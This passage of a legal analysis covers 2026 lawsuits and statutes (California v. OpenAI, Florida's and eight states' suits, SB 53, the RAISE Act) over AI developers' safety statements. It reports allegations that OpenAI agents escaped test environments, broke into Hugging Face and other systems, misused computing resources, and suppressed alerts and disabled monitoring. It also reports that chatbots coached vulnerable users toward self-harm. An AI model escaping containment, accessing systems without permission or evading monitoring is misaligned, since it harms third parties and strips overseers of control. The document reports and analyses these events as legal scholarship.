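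The message is hard to defend as puffery, because it says "unequivocally", or as political speech, because of *Kasky*. A better defence is that Amodei was describing an intention. A promise about the future is fraudulent only if the speaker did not mean to keep it or knew that he could not, so a hurried release a year later would not by itself prove that he deceived anyone in November 2026. He also made the company's own confidence the standard, so a later announcement that a model is safe would be the kind of opinion covered by *Omnicare*. To challenge that announcement, an investor would want a memo in which Anthropic's safety staff wrote that they were not confident, and evidence that Amodei had read it before the release.

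## The 2026 cases over AI developers' safety statements

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and a group of eight states sued the company in October. Four nonprofits sued five developers on 12 November, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Some of these plaintiffs call the companies' published safety statements lies, while others treat them as proof that the companies knew about the danger.

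After California sued OpenAI, International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that no court had ruled on whether the company had broken the state's law or created a nuisance. November press coverage of the other suits mentions no ruling on whether a safety statement was deceptive.

### People v. OpenAI

The case arose from the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

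In his deception claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tests models. The introduction to his complaint mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances instead of quoting them. The table lists those assurances beside the facts he alleges.

| What OpenAI allegedly told people | What California alleges was true |
|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It deliberately left out or removed the protections in its public models while experimenting, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak |
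| It monitored its models robustly and ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing real damage | Agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI and others later found similar attacks, including one on OpenAI's own systems |

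Bonta also relies on what OpenAI has disclosed since July. The Associated Press reports that he cites the company's admission in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can hardly dispute its own disclosures, but to prove that an earlier description of its monitoring was false, the state will need to show that the weakness found in October already existed when OpenAI gave that description. The state does not have to show that OpenAI knew about the weakness.

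Another admission fits the dates better because it concerns the monitoring OpenAI had in place in July. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

Bonta told the press that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK pointed out that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly visited a forbidden website might count as one of them. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give him the details that would show what the incidents involved.

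The injunction Bonta wants would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and someone would have to check that OpenAI does it.

The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would each owe $200,000. If the court instead counted every Californian subscriber who received a misleading statement, a million such subscribers would expose each defendant to $2.5 billion. The court in the Johnson & Johnson case counted individual marketing communications, which is closer to the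 second method.

### Why California chose the Unfair Competition Law

On the title page of his complaint, Bonta cites only the UCL and the section of the Civil Code that lets public officials stop a nuisance. He names neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework in the introduction. He also lists no contract claim, although OpenAI had made safety promises to his office in an October 2025 agreement about its restructuring.

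Despite the omission, Bonta can still use a violation of SB 53 to support a claim under the UCL's "unlawful" prong. His allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies could also cover the framework. But he seeks the UCL's penalties, not the much larger ones in SB 53.

The choice gives him several advantages. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, he might have to show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, which OpenAI itself judges. He would also have to address the fact that OpenAI designated only one of its two framework documents as the official one under SB 53. For a deception claim, he can use a blog post or an interview as well as either framework. SB 53 does forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, whereas good faith is no defence to a deception claim under the UCL.

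In return, Bonta has to prove what people would have understood from the statements, whereas SB 53 would punish a developer for breaking its framework even if it misled no one. Under the UCL's fraudulent prong, OpenAI can argue that its customers never saw the statements or did not care how it ran its internal tests. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled customers as well as the general public helps him respond, and also helps him argue that the statements were commercial speech under *Kasky*.

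Part of his case does not depend on what customers understood. International Business Times UK reports that the UCL claim also covers OpenAI's agents entering other organisations' systems without permission. California's criminal statute against unauthorised computer access is an obvious basis for an "unlawful" claim, but it requires a person to act knowingly, and OpenAI would answer that none of its staff knew what the agents were doing. Whether an AI agent's apparent knowledge counts as its developer's knowledge is an open question. A claim under the "unfair" prong avoids that question, because careless testing can be unfair even if nobody intended the break-in.

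### Unsafe testing as a public nuisance

California's other claim, public nuisance, does not require a misleading statement. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are blocking a public road and polluting a river. Bonta argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, he also accuses the company of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services.

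He also argues that hospitals, businesses and ordinary computer users should not have to pay to defend themselves against an AI company's experiments. Economists would call this an externality, because OpenAI gets the benefit of a risky test while strangers bear part of the risk.

State governments have used nuisance law against whole industries before, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company had no control over the drugs once it had sold them.

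OpenAI is in a worse position than Johnson & Johnson on that point, because it was running the agents itself. Its better argument is that the public did not suffer the harm. Hugging Face is a single company, which can sue for its own losses, and the attacks on power grids and hospitals that Bonta fears have not happened. A court can stop a nuisance before it causes damage, but it would want evidence that serious harm is likely, and a list of what a capable agent might do is weak evidence. The other incidents that came to light after the attack help the state on this question, particularly those involving government health databases.

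Safety statements can still help prove the nuisance claim. Bonta notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen one. The same lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of deception, and a company can be liable for deception if it says too little about a danger, so OpenAI faces legal risk both from the warnings it gave and from any it left out.

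### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objects that California is singling the company out. He has some support, as NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have. But rivals' similar problems would not excuse OpenAI if it described its own testing falsely. They are more relevant to whether the testing was unfair or unreasonable. If nobody in the industry knows how to contain these agents reliably, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the others, though a court could equally conclude that the whole industry was careless.

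According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. Reuters reported that on 16 September the company also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

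These steps matter most to the injunction. A court normally orders a company to stop something only if it is likely to happen again, and OpenAI can say that it has already made the improvements. Bonta answers that OpenAI disclosed serious monitoring failures as late as October.

OpenAI could add that the lawsuit discourages candour. Much of the state's evidence comes from the company's own disclosures, and a laboratory that records every minor lapse will report more incidents than one that does not look for them. The Los Angeles Times quoted the company calling the attack a "warning shot" and pledging more isolated test environments. California's rules of evidence encourage such improvements by generally barring plaintiffs from using safety measures adopted after an accident to prove fault. The rules do not clearly protect a company's own account of what went wrong, and a plaintiff may quote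 OpenAI's remark that agents can take dangerous actions "without proper safeguards".

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to. Their correspondence would show who is right, and a judge may have to read it if the state asks for an order requiring OpenAI to produce documents.

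### Florida v. OpenAI and Altman

Florida's case mostly concerns the people who use ChatGPT and those they harm. The state alleges that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves and helped the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported that the ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of Florida's consumer statute. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, damages and the profits from the alleged misconduct.

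In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state sets several public statements against alleged facts:

- OpenAI's website calls safety "core to our mission". Jan Leike, who led one of its safety teams, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".
- OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. The free version did not check users' ages, and parents could receive alerts only if they had linked their account to their child's.
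- Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI. The team received only 1% to 2%, much of it on the oldest chips.
- The Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model one week of testing instead of the months it needed, so that it could launch a day before Google released a competing model.

Florida alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to test GPT-4o. This allegation is important because the state wants to hold him personally liable, which requires connecting him with the misconduct. The state also alleges that he misled OpenAI's board about safety reviews on several occasions. Consumers never heard those statements and so could not have been deceived by them, but the statements may still persuade a jury that he knew the reviews were incomplete.

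Much of this evidence is second-hand. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations on information and belief. Many of the internal details come from press reports, particularly an April 2026 *New Yorker* article. The state can cite an article in its complaint, but at trial it would generally need the employees' testimony or the company's records.

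Florida's first count alleges unfairness rather than deception. Under Florida law, unfairness covers practices that offend public policy and are immoral, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. The count lists offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing as one such practice. For this claim, the framework is evidence of how much testing OpenAI itself thought was necessary, and Florida does not have to show that a customer read it.

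In September the state also asked for an order barring OpenAI from releasing new models without outside oversight. To grant such an order before trial, a judge normally has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win, so a decision on the merits of the request would give an early indication of how strong the evidence is. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Associated Press (2026) asked for comment on the original suit.

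### The suits by eight states

The eight states that sued in October also focus on users. According to the Associated Press, they allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. They also say the chatbot imitates compassion while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. Reuters reported that the bipartisan group had filed in courts across the country, so different judges may reach different conclusions on similar facts.

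If a chatbot's replies can count as deceptive, the misleading statement may be one that no employee wrote or approved. Good faith is no defence under most consumer statutes, so the lack of human approval may not protect OpenAI. OpenAI will probably argue instead that a reply to one person is not a representation about the product, and that it warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

These states should have less trouble than California in showing that the deception mattered to customers. A parent choosing a chatbot for a 14-year-old cares whether it will discuss methods of suicide, whereas the security of a test environment has little to do with how most people use the product. But if the states seek compensation for injuries, they will have to prove that the chatbot caused them. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve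 the model.

### Executives' warnings as evidence

The nonprofits' suit relies mainly on what executives have said about the dangers of AI, rather than their assurances that it is safe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. The groups quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". A more recent example is the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

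The groups argue that the developers know their systems are dangerous, admit that they cannot reliably control them and continue anyway. They also list incidents from 2026, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. They write that the defendants "must be stopped" and ask for an injunction rather than money.

A court can usually hear a party's own statements as evidence against it, even if they would otherwise be hearsay. Lawyers call these statements admissions, which is misleading because the defendant can still explain or contradict them. If an executive made the statement, the court also has to decide whether he or she was speaking for the company. Altman said in mid-2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but OpenAI did not exist until that December. Musk made his remark about the demon in 2014, long before he had an AI company.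 The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is much better evidence, because the company itself made it in a formal filing to investors.

Even strong admissions do little to support a deception claim, because it is hard to argue that a company concealed a risk when it told the public that its technology might kill them. The warnings are more useful for showing that the companies' conduct is unfair, because they bear on how serious the harm might be and whether the companies knew about it. The developers will say that estimates of what AI in general might do in the future do not show that any particular model is dangerous now. They can also argue that a legislature should decide whether to halt an entire industry. That argument is stronger against a broad injunction than against California's request for better monitoring at one company.

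Under Proposition 64, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. They might be able to do this even if they bought nothing from the developers. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that the California Medical Association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. The nonprofits could use the same reasoning if they spent resources responding to the developers' conduct, not counting money spent on preparing the lawsuit.

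### The federal inquiry

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to reporters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An investigation is not an accusation, and many end without public action. If the FTC finds deception, the most likely result, judging by the privacy cases, is a settlement with a consent order. Unlike private investors, the agency can demand internal documents before it files a case.

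The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of states was seeking information about the July incident. It described the model as one that OpenAI had "released", whereas California says that the agents should have been contained in a research environment. The difference matters because consumer statutes plainly cover a product on sale but apply less obviously to an internal experiment.

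### Which statements are specific enough

The table compares the suits by the work that safety statements do in each.

| Case | Alleged harm | Use of safety statements | Likely difficulty for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People v. OpenAI | Attacks on other organisations' systems and a continuing risk to the public | As deception, and as proof that OpenAI knew the risk | Showing that customers cared about test security, and that the harm was public |
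| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Suicide, violence, addiction and unreliable answers | As deception, and as evidence of poor testing | Causation, and proof of what happened inside OpenAI |
| The eight states' suits | Harm to children and vulnerable adults | As deception, including by the chatbot itself | Causation, and treating a chatbot's replies as the company's claims |
| The nonprofits' suit | Loss of control and possible catastrophe | As admissions of danger | Loss of money or property, and the breadth of the order |

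The most useful statement for California is probably OpenAI's written claim that its environments "are continuously monitored", which can be checked against the company's logs. OpenAI might reply that software recorded everything, even if nobody reacted in time. But a reasonable reader would expect someone to act on the warnings, because monitoring a dangerous experiment has little point otherwise.

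The claim about secure test environments depends more on OpenAI's exact words. If OpenAI wrote that an environment "prevents" models from reaching the internet, the July incident contradicts it. If it wrote that the environment was "designed to prevent" escapes, California would need to show that the design was unreasonable or that OpenAI knew it was failing. The alleged signs of earlier escapes would then be the most important evidence in the case. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to challenge because OpenAI could call it an honest opinion, though the court would read it alongside any more specific claims near it.

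Among Florida's examples, the assurance to parents is stronger than the statement about OpenAI's mission. A claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers concerns the product itself, and parents may well rely on it when deciding whether to let their children use ChatGPT. OpenAI could respond that no reasonable parent takes "safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong. Florida would do better to argue more narrowly that OpenAI may have misled parents if it said protection applied "by default" when they had to turn on an important part of it themselves.

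The 20% pledge poses problems for Florida, even though it is specific. Florida dates it to 2022 and describes it as a share of all OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Those four years had not ended when Florida sued. Florida can answer that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, which suggests that it had abandoned the plan, but an abandoned plan is deceptive only if OpenAI did not intend to carry it out when it announced it. It also seems unlikely that many people subscribed to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

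The framework claim depends on GPT-4o's risk rating. Florida says the strict requirements applied to high-risk systems, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o rated the model's overall risk as medium. OpenAI can therefore argue that those requirements never applied. Florida would have to answer that a one-week evaluation was too rushed to support the rating. The witnesses to ask would be members of the preparedness team, which, according to the complaint, later admitted that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

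## Laws that bind a developer to its own safety framework

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write a safety framework and follow it, so a company can break the law by departing from its framework even if no customer has read it.

### What SB 53 requires

The act applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set that figure at $100 million, according to an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a well-funded newcomer could train a very capable model before the main duties apply to it.

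California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The act itself sets no danger threshold and requires no particular safeguard.

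The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers can meet this legal duty with a system card, which they previously published by choice.

### False statements and fines

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban applies whatever form a statement takes, so it also covers blog posts, speeches and voluntary policies.

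A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption applies only to statements. If a developer honestly misreads its framework and skips a test that the framework required, its announcement that it complied may be exempt, but skipping the test is still a violation.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each time, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. In the spring of 2026, Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year, and it has grown since. The arithmetic at that rate is:

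$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005% of a year's revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales.

The total could be larger because the legislature did not say how to count violations. If a developer runs a model for 90 days without a required safeguard, the state might argue that this is 90 violations, while the developer might argue that it is one. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the act without facing this fine.

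Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It is unclear whether anyone else can base an "unlawful" claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a violation. The restriction covers "a civil penalty described in this section", whereas a private plaintiff would seek restitution or an injunction. A developer would answer that the legislature gave the Attorney General sole control of enforcement to prevent competitors and campaigners from suing over every missed step.

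### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the act.

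The dispute is about one line in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the line lists safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers. The allegation followed a public release, but the line concerns use inside OpenAI.

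The Midas Project reads the line literally and argues that because OpenAI treated the model as High, it needed the misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use and did not have them. OpenAI replies that it meant to require those safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

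OpenAI said in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it could spot a problem only after the fact. It also said that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document used under its framework to show that protections are sufficient. If the Midas Project is right about what the line means, these admissions would make it very hard for OpenAI to show that it complied.

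### How a court would choose between the readings

No court has ruled on the allegation or on how to interpret a framework under SB 53. A judge would probably borrow from contract law and start with the ordinary meaning of the words in context. Each side has a decent textual argument.

OpenAI would point to the neighbouring column of the same table, which explains that the safeguards address the risk of models that could bypass its sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The High level for biological weapons has no misalignment line, which suggests that OpenAI added the line to the cybersecurity row because of the risk described there.

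The Midas Project could answer that the safeguards column contains no such condition. In a separate table that also covers long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it may require a misalignment report if a model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity line applied only when autonomy was present, it would add little to that table, and courts prefer interpretations that give every clause some effect.

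It also matters how people read the line before anyone had a reason to argue about it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, summarised the rule for High cybersecurity models as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with the qualifier "probably". The summary helps the Midas Project because it includes no condition about autonomy. The qualifier helps OpenAI a little because it shows that a careful reader was already unsure.

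If the text is still unclear, under California's Civil Code courts are to interpret a contract against the party that caused the uncertainty, which would be OpenAI. The company would argue for the opposite rule, under which the state must give fair warning before it punishes anyone. But that rule protects people from the government's bad drafting, and OpenAI wrote this text itself and could have changed it at any time before the release.

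OpenAI might still lose on its own reading, because it would have to defend its view that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admits that it has no robust test for this. Some outside testing supports OpenAI's view. Irregular, a security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it made progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI also treated doubt about cybersecurity differently from doubt about autonomy. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence of the capability.

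On balance, the Midas Project has the better reading. But SB 53 binds a developer to its "frontier AI framework", so the Attorney General would first have to prove that the Preparedness Framework had that status in February 2026. The document OpenAI now designates as its frontier AI framework dates from May.

A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing laws on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The state's November lawsuit over the later attack on Hugging Face seeks no penalties under SB 53.

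After that attack, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use. It would be much harder to deny that the agents had long-range autonomy after they had spent more than two days breaking into another company. By then, however, OpenAI had made its new governance framework the official one, which does not contain the disputed line.

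### What happens when a developer rewrites a commitment

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the legislature set no standard for the justification. A developer could meet this duty by writing that the old rule was too expensive.

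The rule still has some force, because a new version of the framework does not excuse a breach of the old one. A developer that skips a required test in March cannot undo the violation by deleting the requirement in April. If a developer starts working under a weaker rule on the first of the 30 days and leaves the stricter text on its website for the rest of them, that text may also mislead anyone who reads it.

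Consumer law also limits a company's ability to change a promise that customers have already paid for. *Gateway Learning* ended in a settlement, but a court had reviewed the FTC's objection to retroactive changes in an earlier case. Orkin, a pest-control company, had sold customers lifetime guarantees with a fixed annual renewal fee, and in 1980 it began raising the fee for about 207,000 of those customers. The FTC ruled that this was unfair, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1988.

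Orkin wrote the fixed fee into its contracts, but few chatbot subscribers have a contract that mentions a safety framework. The case would matter more to a corporate customer that signed a three-year agreement after the developer's sales team presented the framework as part of the product.

Some frameworks allow the developer to weaken a commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

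A developer that uses such a clause is still following its framework, so it does not need to amend the framework. Some of the conditions would be easier for an outsider to enforce than others. OpenAI itself assesses whether overall risk has meaningfully increased, but anyone can check whether the company made a public acknowledgement. If a developer's official framework under SB 53 contained a clause like this and the developer quietly lowered its safeguards to match a competitor, the failure to announce the change would be the easiest violation to prove.

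### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment, its promise to pause if it could not make its own models safe enough. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, but it did not apply to the promise. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its official document and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise, as its "voluntary safety policy".

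In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not later abandon their transparency practices "quietly". Anthropic abandoned the pledge openly, publishing the new policy, recording the change in its log and giving its reasons. SB 53 would have required little more if the pledge had been in the official framework. The episode therefore illustrates the weakness of the statute's rule on changes as much as Anthropic's use of two documents.

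Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's perspective, is more critical. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations for them. She argues that the rest of the industry will copy this arrangement.

She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the old pledge had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but the same pressure is a serious difficulty for any law of this kind. If crossing a threshold triggers a burdensome legal duty, and the developer judges whether its own model has crossed it, the developer has a reason to decide that the model has not.

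A customer or investor who wanted to sue over the withdrawal could claim only deception, and publicly changing a policy is not deceptive in itself.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer's own framework contained. A repeat violation could have cost up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the fines and brought most of the text close to California's.

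As amended, the act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet. It differs from SB 53 mainly in supervision.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
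| Supervising body | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not supervise frameworks | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for penalties | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |

New York's new office is probably the most important difference. California considered letting its Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but removed that power from the bill. If New York officials find frameworks too vague, they may be able to issue rules instead of waiting for the legislature. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to examining companies that know more about their own risks than it does.

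The shorter deadline for reporting incidents could also matter. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident leaves the developer less time to settle on a favourable account, although it does not speed up discovery of the incident.

### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

Critics of SB 53 argue that it makes modest promises even more attractive, because it punishes a company for missing its own target but not for setting a low one. The bill's history gives this argument some support. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final act requires them to describe how they approach testing.

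OpenAI's two documents provide better evidence. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level in cybersecurity. In its official framework under SB 53, it describes the same capability in almost the same words, as Tier 3, but promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" and a limit on deployment, not a halt. When Astra reached the Critical level in September, the promise to halt was therefore only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

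Precise promises do expose developers to trouble, because outsiders can check them in a way they cannot check a general statement that a developer takes honesty seriously. In August 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

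A reasonable argument for the flexible approach, which Gallagher cites from Dean Ball, is that AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to write good technical standards, so technologists should lead. An official rule written in early 2024 might have required months of testing for risks that turned out to be minor, and might have ignored agents that attack other companies' computers. The legislature also set a minimum, because a framework that omits any of the ten topics does not comply. The first judge to decide a case will have to determine how much a developer must write about each topic.

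The objection is sound overall, but it applies mainly to relying on SB 53 alone. Large customers, insurers and investors may still demand detailed commitments.

### Who checks compliance?

SB 53 does not require an outsider to examine whether a developer has followed its framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, with a summary going to the Attorney General. The Assembly committee's analysis lists removing that requirement among the changes made to address opposition. Illinois, by contrast, has legislated for audits.

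Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

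Employees are probably a better source than any of these documents. The act prohibits a developer from retaliating against safety staff who tell the Attorney General they have reasonable cause to believe it has violated the act. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. In the Codex dispute, for example, the crucial witnesses would be employees who knew how widely OpenAI used the model in-house and what protections it had at the time. But whistleblowers are an unreliable substitute for inspection, because they risk their careers and many own shares that would lose value if the company got into trouble.

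Another of Gallagher's examples shows how hard it is to check compliance from outside. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week later it published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been using the new model. That is an inference, and Google may have run every test its framework required. An auditor with access to the company's records could have quickly found out whether it had.

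However, an audit requirement would not fix a weak framework. Gallagher concedes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows its official document, because in her view the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak, as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that California is forcing it to publish opinions about a controversial subject. Courts usually allow a state to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product, such as its ingredients, but they examine other compelled speech much more strictly.

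The most helpful precedent for a developer is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In September 2024, a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies reveal their views on controversial political questions. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them. In August 2024, the same court had ruled against another California law, which required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

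SB 53 resembles those laws because it requires a company to explain how it defines a danger and responds to it. But "extremism" is a judgement about other people's political speech, whereas the dangers in SB 53 are weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. Much of the required information is also factual, such as whether a developer ran a test and what the result was. The state would probably have the most trouble defending the requirement that a developer explain what would count as a catastrophic capability, since experts disagree about that.

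xAI's challenge to a different California law gives an early sign of how judges may treat AI disclosures. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that it compelled speech and destroyed the value of trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The decision was preliminary, and a summary of datasets is more plainly factual than a safety framework, so it gives the state only modest encouragement.

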